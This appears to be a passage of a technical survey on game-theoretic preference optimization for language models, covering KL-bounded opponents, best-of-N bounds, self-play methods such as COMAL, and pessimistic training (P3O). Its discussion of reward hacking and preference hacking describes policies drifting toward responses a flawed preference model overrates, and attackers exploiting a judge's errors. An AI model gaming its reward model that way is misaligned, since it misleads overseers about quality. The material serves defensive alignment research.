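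A KL radius that looks small can admit opponents very different from μ. If an opponent plays only the responses in some set E, in the same proportions as μ, its divergence from μ is log(1/μ(E)). A ball of radius ρ therefore contains μ conditioned on any event with probability at least e^(−ρ). With ρ = 0.69, the opponent can play only the half of μ's responses that do best against the policy. With ρ = 2.3 it can play only the best tenth, and with ρ = 4.6 only the best hundredth.

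The worst-case win rate over a KL ball of radius log(1/α) is therefore no higher than the CVaR at level α. For α = 2/3, the radius is 0.405, and "always A" has a worst-case win rate of 0.369, compared with 0.4 under CVaR.

The divergence between two language models adds up over the tokens they write, so long responses use up the radius quickly. If an opponent's divergence from μ averages 0.004 per token, it reaches 2 over 500 tokens. A divergence of 2 lets an opponent use only the 13.5% of μ's responses that suit it best.

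Best-of-N sampling, in which the opponent submits the highest-scoring of N responses from μ, is a useful benchmark because anyone with access to a model can do it without training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from μ is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers give as the exact value. If a model has two equally likely responses, for instance, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is close when each response is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the N draws, as is usual for long texts.

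The table gives the radius that is always large enough to contain best-of-N. The KL, chi-squared and total variation columns all come from one calculation, in which the winning draw's rank u, scaled to between 0 and 1, has density N·u^(N−1).

| N | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation | Density ratio | √(KL/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 4 | 0.56 |
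| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 0.78 | 16 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 0.95 | 100 | 1.34 |

These opponents can greatly lower a policy's win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-N wins at most N/(N + 1) of its comparisons with the model it samples from. It comes close to that limit if the judge always prefers the response with the higher score and ties are rare. A policy identical to μ then wins half the time against μ but only about 20% of the time against best-of-4 sampling from μ.

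The last column is a common bound on the loss in win rate. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance from μ is at most √(ρ/2), and because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the policy's win rate can't fall by more than that. But the bound soon becomes useless as ρ grows. For a policy that wins 0.9 against μ, it guarantees a win rate of at least 0.34 within the radius for best-of-4, but no win rate above 0 within the radius for best-of-16.

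A sharper bound treats each verdict as a coin toss. If the policy wins with probability m against μ and v against ν, then

v log(v/m) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − m)) ≤ KL(ν‖μ),

because reducing a response to a win or a loss can't increase the divergence. For m = 0.9, this guarantees 0.45 within the radius for best-of-4 and 0.08 within the radius for best-of-16. It reaches zero at ρ = log 10 = 2.3, where the opponent may be able to play only responses that always win. No better bound is possible without knowing more than m.

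### When limiting the opponent stops helping

So far the policy has been fixed. A developer would instead choose the policy with the highest worst-case win rate over the set. In the example with the density ratio capped at 1.5, that policy plays A with probability 3/7 and C with probability 4/7. Its worst-case win rate is 0.514, compared with 0.4 for always playing A.

The guarantee of 0.514 is barely above 1/2 because the set almost contains the minimax winner. Once the set does contain it, the guarantee is exactly 1/2, by the argument used earlier for lists of opponents. The minimax winner (1/7 A, 2/7 B, 4/7 C) is 0.143 from the uniform μ in KL divergence, 0.286 in chi-squared and 0.238 in total variation, and its largest density ratio to μ is 1.71.

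A KL radius of 0.193, which is enough to contain best-of-2 for any model, is already past the threshold, so the developer gets the same guarantee as from preparing for every possible opponent. The threshold is higher if the minimax winner is far from μ, which is likely when μ is a weak model.

### Choosing the radius

If the only uncertainty is about how often each known opponent appears, statistics can set the radius. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) describes the standard method. For n observations that fall into k categories, a KL ball around the observed frequencies contains the true ones with about 95% probability if its radius is

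ρ = q/(2n),

where q is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose a developer has seen 100 opponent responses, split evenly between A, B and C. Then q is 5.99, the radius is 0.030, and the worst-case win rate of "always A" is 0.507. With 1,000 observations, the radius is 0.003 and the worst case is 0.547.

Ten times as much data therefore reduces the loss by only about a factor of three, from 0.060 to 0.019. For small radii, the loss grows with the square root of the radius, as *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) derives for a general family of divergences. For KL, the loss is approximately √(2ρ · Var), so if two policies have the same average win rate, the one whose win rate varies less between opponents has the better worst case. For total variation, the loss is instead proportional to the radius.

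The method works well when the categories are a list of rival models. With 20 rivals and 1,000 recorded encounters, the radius is 0.015. The method fails if every possible text is its own category, because q grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories, which makes the radius enormous.

A confidence set also accounts only for sampling error in estimating the mixture of opponents at the time of the observations, so a competitor that launches next year can be far outside it. No formula covers that kind of change, and the developer has to choose which opponents to include. Best-of-N gives one scale for this choice. Past rivals could give another, but measuring their KL divergence from μ requires the probabilities they assign to their own responses, which the owner of a closed model does not have to disclose. Estimating how often a rival beats the policy requires only samples, so a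 list of actual rivals is often more practical.

### One budget for each prompt or one for all

With many prompts, a developer can limit the opponent's divergence on each prompt or only the average across prompts. A limit on each prompt is stricter, but it lets the developer do the calculation separately for each prompt, because the hardest opponent on one prompt doesn't affect which opponents are allowed on another.

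Suppose two prompts are equally common. Prompt 1 is the running example, and on prompt 2 the policy's win rate is 0.567 whatever the opponent does. If the opponent's divergence is limited to 0.1 on each prompt, a policy that always plays A on prompt 1 has a worst-case win rate of 0.460 there and 0.513 on average. If only the average divergence is limited to 0.1, the opponent can keep to the known distribution on prompt 2 and diverge by 0.2 on prompt 1. This lowers the win rate to 0.420 on prompt 1 and 0.493 on average.

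The difference is greater for rare prompts. If 1% of prompts concern medication doses, an average budget of 0.05 lets the opponent use 5 on each of them and none elsewhere, which is enough to play only its best 0.7% of responses about doses. The policy could then lose nearly every comparison about doses, though its overall win rate would fall by at most one percentage point. An average budget is therefore suited to modeling a specialist competitor, while a limit on each prompt is suited to modeling one that is slightly better at everything.

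Penalizing divergence avoids the choice between limiting it on each prompt and limiting its average. Munos and colleagues average the divergence over prompts, and so does *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Because the penalty has the same weight on every prompt, the opponent solves a separate problem for each one, and the objective is the average of the soft minimums. The opponent still moves further from the known distribution on prompts where the policy's win rate varies more between responses, as it would under a limit on the average. Best-of-N fits either kind of limit, since Beirami and colleagues prove their bound for every prompt and therefore for the average.

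### Best-of-N against a different opponent

Best-of-N can produce the policy's responses as well as the opponent's. The developer draws several samples from the reference policy and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Benchmarks often compare these responses with those of a strong outside model instead of the reference policy. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove bounds for both comparisons in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

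They assume that a true reward ranks all responses, so there are no cycles. The reward model's error ε is how often it disagrees with the true reward about two responses from the reference policy. Against the reference policy, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of any other policy π′ by at most a constant times

N · ε · log(1/ε) + E,

where E measures how much of π′'s probability is on responses that the reference policy produces too rarely for N samples to find them reliably. The first part is the cost of reward hacking. More samples make it likelier that the top-scoring response is one that the reward model overrates.

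If the opponent can be any policy whose density ratio to the reference policy is at most L, the first part of the bound is multiplied by L and E stays the same. With ε = 0.001 and N = 10, setting L = 10 raises the first part from 0.07 to 0.69. The bound also has an unspecified constant, so it guarantees very little in this case.

The opponent matters here even though preferences have no cycles. With a perfect reward model, the first part would be zero for every opponent. But Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses, and another opponent may play the misjudged responses up to L times as often as the reference policy does.

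They also study a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the N samples, which stops reward hacking from getting worse as N grows. Against the reference policy, its bound is E′ + M · ε + 1/N, again up to a constant, where E′ is like E but with M in place of the number of samples. Against another opponent, the bound becomes L · E′ + L · M · ε + √(M/N). The last term shrinks more slowly here because an opponent may concentrate on responses with scores close to the cutoff, where small errors in estimating the cutoff change many results. With M = 10, reducing the last term to 0.1 takes 1,000 samples, compared with 10 against the reference policy.

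A uniform cap on the density ratio is a demanding assumption for long texts. If an opponent gives each token of a 500-token response 1% more probability than the reference policy does, the ratio for that response is about 145. Sriraman and Block leave open whether the factor L is necessary and whether further assumptions about the opponent would restore the faster rate in N.

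## How is the hardest opponent found during training?

A developer can't know in advance which mixture of the K opponents will be hardest, because that depends on the policy, which is still in training. The policy and the mixture are therefore usually adjusted together over many rounds. In each round, the policy trains against the current mixture, and the mixture then shifts toward the opponents the policy beats least often.

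### Multiplicative weights over a list

The multiplicative-weights method gives every opponent a weight, equal at the start, and repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to maximize its win rate against the opponents, mixed in proportion to their weights.
2. Measure this policy's win rate w_k against each opponent k.
3. Multiply the weight of opponent k by e^(−η·w_k), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

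The step size η sets how fast the weights change. After T rounds, the developer has T policies and deploys them as a mixture, drawing one at random for each answer.

In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.7. Here are three rounds with η = 1 and all three responses as opponents.

| Round | Weights on A, B, C | Best reply | Its win rate against the mixture | Worst case of the policies so far, mixed equally |
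|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | A | 0.567 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.23, 0.42 | C | 0.546 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.29, 0.27, 0.44 | C | 0.532 | 0.433 |

After round 1, B loses the most weight because A beats it so often, while C, which beats A, gains the most. C is then the best reply for two rounds. The resulting mixture of one-third A and two-thirds C already has a better worst case than any single response, which can guarantee at most 0.4. B first becomes the best reply in round 8, which raises the worst case to 0.46. By then the weights are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.57, almost exactly the minimax winner's probabilities.

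### Why the number of rounds depends on log K

If every weight starts at 1 and the weights are not rescaled, the total starts at K. The guarantee V is the best worst-case win rate that any policy can reach against the list. Each round's policy is a best reply to the mixture, so it beats the mixture at least a fraction V of the time. By Hoeffding's lemma, the round then multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηV + η²/8).

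Let w be the worst-case win rate of the final mixture of T policies. The hardest opponent for that mixture ends with weight e^(−ηTw), which can't exceed the total. Therefore

e^(−ηTw) ≤ K · e^(−ηTV + Tη²/8).

Taking logarithms and choosing the best step size, η = √(8 ln K/T), gives

w ≥ V − √(ln K/(2T)).

So ln(K)/(2ε²) rounds are enough to come within ε of the guarantee. Lipton and Young's bound on the length of a list of responses has the same form, and the T policies are in effect such a list. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives 461 rounds for 10 opponents and 1,382 for 1,000. The number of rounds only triples when there are a hundred times as many opponents, because the hardest opponent's share of the weight can grow exponentially from its starting value of 1/K.

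The number of judgments per round still grows in proportion to K, because the developer has to measure K win rates. At 400 judgments per opponent, which keeps the standard error at or below 0.025, a round takes 4,000 judgments for 10 opponents and 400,000 for 1,000. The total over all rounds rises from 1.8 million judgments to 553 million.

Training a language model to a true best reply hundreds of times is also unrealistic. If each run stops within δ of the best reply, the bound on w falls by δ. Developers usually take one modest training step per round instead, which the proof above doesn't cover.

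### One model on both sides

If every policy is a possible opponent, there are too many responses to store a weight for each. But weights that sum to 1 are a probability distribution, and a language model already represents one over all the texts it can write. A second model could therefore play the opponent, although the symmetry of the game makes a second model unnecessary.

Suppose the policy π also learns by multiplicative weights, raising each response according to how often it beats the opponent ν:

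π_new(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ ν)).

The opponent lowers each response according to how often the policy beats it:

ν_new(y) ∝ ν(y) · exp(−η P(π ≻ y)).

Since P(π ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ π), the second update equals ν(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π)) apart from a constant factor, which rescaling removes. If π and ν start identical, their updates are the same and they stay identical, so one model can play both sides by training against its own latest version. In the example, a model that starts with a third on each response moves to 35.5% A, 30.1% B and 34.4% C after one round with η = 1.

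Swamy and colleagues proposed self-play of this kind for any learning algorithm with a suitable guarantee, and used standard reinforcement learning to carry it out, mainly on robotic and game tasks. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* presents an independently developed method for fine-tuning language models. In each round the model generates responses, a preference model compares them, and training pushes the log-probability of each response up or down by

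η · (P(y ≻ π) − 1/2).

A response becomes more likely if it beats the current model more than half the time. The threshold of 1/2 approximates an exact normalizing term, which would take too much computation for text. In the example, the exact term is 0.503. The guarantee covers the average of the policies over all rounds, but the latest policy may keep cycling, which is a known problem with self-play.

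### When the opponents differ from the policy's own options

Self-play looks for a minimax winner of the game in which both sides have the same responses. If the opponents are only A and B but the policy can also play C, the best policy mixes A and C and guarantees a win rate of 0.614, as calculated earlier. Self-play over all three responses leads to the minimax winner, which wins only 0.5 against each opponent, and self-play over A and B alone leads to always playing A, which has a worst case of 0.5. The hardest mixture of opponents is 5/7 A and 2/7 B. A copy of the best policy can't represent this mixture because that policy never plays B, so the developer has to keep separate weights for the opponents.

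The loss can be more serious when opponents have responses that the policy lacks. A model that can write only A and B never faces C in self-play, so it learns to play A every time, which wins 0.3 against C. If C were on its list of opponents, the model could reach the 0.386 calculated earlier. Likewise, more rounds of self-play won't expose a model to a rival's style that it never produces itself.

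### Does a population of opponents help?

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, train a policy against a whole group. In their basic version, each of n players updates against the other n − 1. A player's new probability for a response is proportional to the geometric mean of the others' probabilities for it, multiplied by

exp(η × the response's average win rate against the others).

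This is an average over opponents, not a minimum, so the players train against an equal mixture of them. Maximizing the average can give a much lower worst-case win rate than maximizing the minimum. Against B and C, for example, always playing A has the highest average win rate (0.6) but wins only 0.3 of games against C, while another strategy wins at least 0.557 against each.

Under the formal objective, a response wins only if it beats the whole group at once, whereas the update uses averages of pairwise comparisons. With three equally good players, each wins a third of the time under the formal objective and half the time in pairwise comparisons.

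Suppose all n players end up with the same policy π* and, ignoring the KL penalty, none can raise its average win rate against the others by switching policies. That average is the win rate against π*, so no policy beats π* more than half the time, and π* is a minimax winner. Adding players therefore gives no stronger guarantee than the usual two-player one. Wu and colleagues state that when all players share one preference function, the average policy approaches such an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. They claim no formal guarantee when the players' preference functions differ. Their experiments ran for three rounds, too few for that rate to guarantee much.

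Their way of measuring progress also needs care. The duality gap of a policy usually means the best win rate that any opponent has against it, minus the policy's own lowest win rate. These two numbers add up to 1, so

duality gap = 1 − 2 × (worst-case win rate).

The gap is 0 for a minimax winner and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for always playing A. In the multiplayer version, Wu and colleagues hold the opponents fixed and measure only how much the policy could gain by switching. If the opponents all play B, always playing A has a multiplayer gap of 0, even though C beats A 70% of the time.

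In the variant that Wu and colleagues use most, the opponents are earlier versions of the same model, and recent versions get more weight. An old version does not get more weight for beating the current model. The current model generates both responses in every training pair, and the loss uses the older versions only as reference points for the current model's probabilities, so the training data may not show when an old version beats the new one.

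Blending several reference points may still make training more stable. A version trained this way from Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 52.3% on the Arena-Hard benchmark with GPT-5-mini as judge, compared with 48.0% for iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), a two-player self-play method with a KL penalty. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses a fixed opponent, as Arena-Hard does, the scores were much closer, at 57.3% and 56.1%.

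### Solving the game among sampled responses

A developer can also look for the hardest opponent after training, separately for each prompt. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample N responses from the reference policy and use a preference model to compare every pair. They then solve the resulting matrix game with the linear program that finds a minimax winner, which is a probability distribution over the responses, and sample the answer from it. With N = 64, this requires 2,016 comparisons per prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

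Their guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, ε, is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the reference policy. The second is a coverage number R, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest response. If

N ≥ 4 · ln(2/ε) · R,

then the duality gap is at most 3εR, and the worst-case win rate is at least 1/2 − 1.5εR. For three equally likely responses and ε = 0.02, 56 samples are enough to guarantee a win rate of 0.41.

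Samples beyond the threshold don't improve the bound, because the remaining error comes from the preference model. The threshold exists because an opponent may play a response that the sample missed. With 64 samples, a response that the reference policy generates 1% of the time has a 53% chance of being missing. If C is missing, the matrix game contains only A and B, and its solution is to play A, which loses to C.

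The theorem guarantees almost nothing for open-ended text. R is never smaller than the number of possible responses, so N must exceed that number. With only a million possible responses, the bound on the gap is trivial unless ε is below one in three million.

Hosseini and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in general, because the average error can be small even when the error on one pair is large. With 100 equally likely responses and ε = 0.001, the preference model can be wrong by 0.07 when comparing the two best responses and right about every other pair. Its table is then the same whichever of the two is truly better, so any method has a gap of at least 0.035 in one of the two cases. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8.5 regardless of the size of R.

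Solving the linear program becomes slow as N grows, so Hosseini and colleagues also offer a self-play method related to multiplicative weights. It comes within δ of a win rate of 1/2 in the sampled game after (2 ln N + 0.5)/δ rounds. For δ = 0.05, this is 177 rounds with 64 responses and 232 with 256. Each round takes about 16 times as much computation in the larger game, because the work per round grows with N².

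In the experiments, both methods faced one fixed opponent, the reference answer in each dataset. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, solving the game among 64 samples raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on a summarization dataset, and from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8% on two datasets of general requests. Picking the sample with the highest average win rate against the others scored 72.5%, 67.9% and 45.7%. With 100 prompts per dataset, these differences of roughly 1 to 3 points between solving the game and picking by average could be due to chance.

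The scores are also similar because one response beat all the others in 73.8% of the samples of 64 that Hosseini and colleagues examined, and both rules choose that response. Testing against a fixed opponent can't show whether mixing helps in the remaining quarter, because mixing helps by protecting against an opponent that adapts.

### COMAL's results against other trained models

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with several opponents. Its algorithm solves the game with a KL penalty around a reference policy, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. The paper proves that the policies converge to a minimax winner if some minimax winner has a nonzero chance of giving each response the starting model can write. This condition holds for A, B and C. It fails when one response beats all the others, and it is hard to believe for open-ended text, since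 the minimax winner would have to give every bad answer some of the time.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 64,000 prompts for 18 rounds, replacing the reference policy every six rounds. The judge averaged the preference probabilities of two Bradley–Terry reward models. The opponents were the starting model and models trained from it by DPO, IPO, iterative IPO (which repeats IPO from the newest version) and INPO. For Llama, they also used versions of iterative IPO and INPO with a larger penalty. The table gives win rates in percent and leaves out each model's tie with itself.

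| Method | Llama, against the starting model | Llama, lowest | Qwen, against the starting model | Qwen, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL | 90.4 | 60.3 | 90.7 | 56.9 |
| Iterative IPO | 94.2 | 39.8 | 91.7 | 43.1 |
| INPO | 92.9 | 35.8 | 90.8 | 42.1 |
| DPO | 92.4 | 21.4 | 90.7 | 20.5 |
| IPO | 93.0 | 20.8 | 91.4 | 21.4 |

A developer who looked only at win rates against the starting model would choose iterative IPO both times and rank COMAL last or tied for last. But COMAL beat every other model, and its lowest result was against iterative IPO in both cases. The five trained models in each set fall into a single order with no cycles, as they would if COMAL had just been better at raising one common score, so these results aren't evidence that COMAL handles cycles better.

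The judge that scored these comparisons was also the judge used in training. Liu and colleagues chose this to test how well each method optimizes a known preference function, but other judges might not agree with the results. With GPT-4 as judge and a fixed opponent, COMAL ranked first on AlpacaEval with Llama (53.5%, against 51.6% for INPO). It came second to iterative IPO on AlpacaEval with Qwen and on Arena-Hard with both models. Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed opponent doesn't match COMAL's objective.

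### Testing a worst-case claim

The lowest win rate against a few saved models is only an upper limit on the true worst case, since an untested opponent may win more often. COMAL's 60.3% can't be its worst case over all policies, because it would win only 50% of the time against a copy of itself. None of the seven opponents in the Llama experiment was trained specifically to beat COMAL, and all of them started from the same model, so they may share blind spots.

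Testing a policy against saved models is better for disproving a claim about its worst-case win rate than for supporting one. COMAL beat the Llama version of iterative IPO 60.3% of the time, so iterative IPO's duality gap is at least 0.2. INPO's gap is at least 0.28. Sampling error aside, neither model is a minimax winner under the judge used in these comparisons. For COMAL, the comparisons only show that the gap is at least zero, which is true of any policy.

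To make the test harder, the developer freezes the policy and trains a new model, the attacker, to win as many comparisons with it as possible. This is ordinary training against one fixed opponent. If the attacker wins 58% of its comparisons on fresh prompts, the policy's worst-case win rate is at most 42%, and its duality gap is at least 0.16. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 1.6 percentage points.

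A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because the attacker may be weak. Against a policy that always plays A, an attacker that can write only A and B never does better than a tie, even though C would win 70% of the time. Attackers should therefore start from several different models and get at least as much training as the policy had. This takes a lot of compute: each iterative run in the COMAL experiments took around 100 hours on eight GPUs, and matching that for an attacker would take as much again. A second judge or human raters should also check the attacker's winning responses, since it may have learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes.

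Sampling can also find a strong opponent, and it takes less compute. For each prompt, the developer draws N candidate responses, preferably from several models, estimates how often each one beats the frozen policy, and keeps the best. The developer then needs to re-estimate the win rate of that response against fresh draws from the policy, because selecting the highest estimate favors lucky candidates. If 64 candidates each had a true win rate of 0.5 and the developer scored each on 25 comparisons, the best would typically appear to win more than 70% of the time.

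## What happens when the preferences that score the opponents are uncertain?

The worst-case win rates so far are calculated as if the preference function were known. In practice, a developer estimates it from a limited number of labeled comparisons, and the estimate is least reliable for responses that rarely or never appear in the data. During training, a policy can shift toward responses that the estimate overrates. Gupta and colleagues call this preference hacking.

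One safeguard is to assume the worst about the preferences as well as the opponent. Let 𝒫 be the set of preference functions consistent with the data. Gupta and colleagues include every function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, within a chosen margin. The developer then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

min P(π ≻ ν) over all opponents ν and all P in 𝒫.

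If 𝒫 contains a single function, the solution is the minimax winner and the guaranteed win rate is 1/2. If 𝒫 contains more than one, the guaranteed win rate is at most 1/2 and can be much lower.

### Why copying the opponent no longer wins half the time

When preferences are known, the policy can guarantee a win rate of 1/2 because it can copy its opponent. With uncertain preferences, an adversary picks both the opponent's response and the preference function, but the policy can copy only the response.

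Gupta and colleagues give an example with three responses. Users always prefer y₁ to y₂, but nobody has compared y₃ with either of them, so P(y₁ ≻ y₃) and P(y₂ ≻ y₃) could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin to choose between two plans. In one, the opponent plays y₁ and users always prefer y₁ to y₃. In the other, the opponent plays y₃ and users always prefer y₃ to y₁. A policy that plays y₁ and y₃ half the time each will match the opponent's response half the time, which is a tie, and lose the other half. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is only 1/4.

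No policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/4. If the opponent always plays y₃ and users prefer y₃ to everything else, a policy can win only by also playing y₃, and it wins that tie half the time. Its win rate is therefore half the probability that it plays y₃. The same holds for y₁. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2 and the guarantee is at most 1/4. Playing y₁ and y₃ half the time each reaches 1/4, and this cautious policy also wins at least half the time against y₂.

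Assuming the worst about uncertain preferences therefore makes the policy play an untested response half the time. Gupta and colleagues point out that assuming the worst about uncertain rewards has the opposite effect. Untested responses get low scores, so the policy avoids them. With preferences, the opponent may play an untested response, and in the worst case, users prefer it to every other response. The policy can then avoid losing only by playing the same response, which results in a tie.

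The cautious policy can then lose to the response that the data favor. Let γ be the true value of P(y₁ ≻ y₃). A policy that always plays y₁ ties with the cautious policy's y₁ and beats its y₃ with probability γ, so its win rate against the cautious policy is

½ · ½ + ½ · γ = 1/4 + γ/2.

The first version of the paper gives the win rate of always playing y₁ as 1/2 + γ/2, which is too high by 1/4. The correct rate is 1/4 + γ/2, so always playing y₁ has the advantage only if γ is above 1/2, and it wins at most 75% of the time.

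### More untested responses

The problem grows with the number of untested responses. Suppose nobody has compared n of the responses with y₁, with y₂ or with one another. Any policy gives at least one of the n + 1 responses other than y₂ a probability of 1/(n + 1) or less. If the opponent always plays that response and users prefer it to everything else, the policy's win rate is at most 1/(2(n + 1)). Playing all n + 1 equally often achieves this maximum, so the cautious policy gives n/(n + 1) of its probability to untested responses.

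| Untested responses | Their share of the cautious policy | Guarantee | Win rate of "always y₁" against it, if users always prefer y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.005 | 0.995 |

A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of the texts a language model could write. If 𝒫 allowed any preference about all the others, the guarantee would be practically zero and the cautious policy would write almost only untested text. A learned preference model shrinks 𝒫 by generalizing from the responses it was trained on to similar ones, but the cautious objective was introduced because it is unclear how far to trust that generalization.

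When there are few responses, collecting even a small number of the missing comparisons can raise the guarantee. In the three-response example, suppose ten users compare y₁ with y₃ and seven prefer y₁. A 95% confidence interval for P(y₁ ≻ y₃) is then about 0.40 to 0.89. Restricting 𝒫 to values in that interval raises the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.42 and lowers the best policy's share of y₃ from 50% to 21%. If 28 of 40 users prefer y₁, the whole interval is above 1/2, so the best policy always chooses y₁ and has a guarantee of 1/2, even though nobody has compared y₂ with y₃.

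### Allowing only opponents that the data cover

Gupta and colleagues address this by leaving preferences uncertain but restricting the opponent to responses that are well represented in the data. In the example, the opponent may play only y₁ and y₂. Always playing y₁ ties with y₁ and beats y₂, so the guaranteed win rate returns to 1/2 and the policy no longer plays y₃. But the developer gives up any protection against an opponent that plays y₃.

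For larger problems, the restriction depends on a coverage number C ≥ 1. Let π_data be the policy that generated the responses in the data. A set of policies is covered if, for any two policies in it and any two preference functions in 𝒫, the mean squared difference between the two functions on pairs of responses from those policies is at most C times that difference on pairs from π_data. The set can include every policy whose density ratio to π_data is at most √C. With C = 4, for example, an opponent may produce any response up to twice as often as π_data does.

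Let ε be the largest average absolute difference between any two functions in 𝒫 on pairs from π_data. If the true preferences are in 𝒫, then the restricted cautious policy wins against every covered opponent with probability at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε).

The proof compares the cautious policy with the minimax winner of the game played under the true preferences, where both players must be covered. That minimax winner wins at least half the time against every covered opponent. Under another preference function in 𝒫, its win rate can drop by at most the amount that function differs from the true preferences on the two players' responses, and the coverage condition limits this difference. The cautious policy has the highest worst-case win rate over 𝒫, so its worst case is at least as good as the minimax winner's. The argument omits the KL penalties used in practical training.

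The bound is loose. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, it guarantees a win rate of only 0.1. If the covered policies are those whose density ratio is at most √C, they produce any pair of responses at most C times as often as it appears in the data, so the average disagreement is at most Cε. The same proof then guarantees a win rate of 1/2 − Cε, or 0.46 for the same numbers.

### What the data must cover to find a minimax winner

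A developer might hope for a policy that beats or ties with every opponent, including those the data don't cover. Under Bradley–Terry, something similar is possible with limited data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* presents a variant of DPO that trains a policy whose average score comes close to that of any policy the data cover well, even if the data don't cover other policies. The paper measures a policy π's coverage by the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the responses y that π produces, assuming that the data come from the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy plays y₁ and y₂ equally often, a policy that always plays y₁ has a coverage of 2.

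The same paper proves that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences. Even if the data cover a minimax winner well, they may not contain enough information to find one.

Suppose, for example, that the data contain only comparisons between y₁ and y₂, and each beats the other with probability 1/2. In one possible world, y₁ beats y₃ with probability 3/4 and y₂ always loses to y₃, so always playing y₁ is a minimax winner. In another, y₁ and y₂ swap roles, so always playing y₂ is a minimax winner. The data cover both policies, but no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two worlds.

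Every policy has a worst-case win rate of 5/12 or less in at least one of these worlds. Let s be the share of y₃ in the policy. The policy's win rate against y₃, averaged over the two worlds, is 3/8 + s/8, because each of the other responses beats y₃ 3/4 of the time in one world and never in the other. Its win rate against the minimax winner is 1/2 − s/4 in both worlds. If s is at most 1/3, the average against y₃ is at most 5/12, so the win rate against y₃ is at most 5/12 in at least one world. If s is larger, the win rate against the minimax winner is below 5/12 in both. The duality gap therefore stays at 1/6 or more, no matter how much data the developer collects. Playing all three responses equally often achieves a worst-case win rate of 5/12 in both worlds.

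Under Bradley–Terry, this can't happen, because two responses that tie have the same score and do equally well against any third.

This result is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' bound, which applies only to covered opponents. A policy that always plays y₁ ties with everything the data cover in both worlds, but in the second world it loses every comparison with y₃, which the data don't cover.

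To protect against y₃ as well, the developer needs comparisons that involve it. Cui and Du proposed a condition called unilateral coverage in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022). As Gupta and colleagues describe it, the data must determine how the target policy fares against every possible response, but not how the other responses fare against one another. If the target policy always plays the same one of m possible responses, this takes m − 1 kinds of comparison, whereas covering all pairs takes m(m − 1)/2. This is why the 40 comparisons of y₁ with y₃ were enough in the earlier example.

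For text, even m − 1 is infeasible, and Gupta and colleagues see no hope of meeting the condition with the small datasets used to train language models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves a guarantee for a self-play version of its method under a local coverage condition, which is stronger than coverage of one policy but much weaker than unilateral coverage.

### P3O, a practical version

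Gupta and colleagues turned the restricted objective into a training method called Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization, or P3O. It replaces each part that is too hard to compute with an approximation:

- Instead of a strict limit on opponents, it uses the penalties that lead to the soft minimum described earlier.
- The logarithm in the soft minimum makes it hard to estimate gradients from small batches, so P3O trains against an average of the policy's own past versions, optionally blended with π_data.
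- Instead of a strict set 𝒫, it uses a second preference model that starts as a copy of the best-fitting one and pays a penalty for disagreeing with it about pairs from the data.

Each step updates the policy to raise its win rate and the second preference model to lower it. The second model is penalized heavily for departing from the original model on familiar responses, but only lightly for scoring unusual ones lower, so the policy gains little from responses that win only because of an error in the original model. The second approximation is an upper bound on an objective that the policy is trained to maximize, so the guarantee proved for the exact objective doesn't apply to P3O.

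The researchers directly tested the restriction on opponents only in games with three responses. They drew 500 pairs, varied how often y₃ appeared from 0% to 20%, and searched a grid of policies, opponents and preference tables. A version with a mild pull toward the data did consistently well when y₃ was rare and users disliked it. When users preferred y₃, methods without pessimism could do better, because even a few comparisons showed how good it was.

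In the language-model experiments, the responses in the data were similar to the reference policy's, so the researchers switched off the separate pull toward the data. This made the opponent an average of past policies, so the experiments tested the pessimistic preference model more than the limit on opponents.

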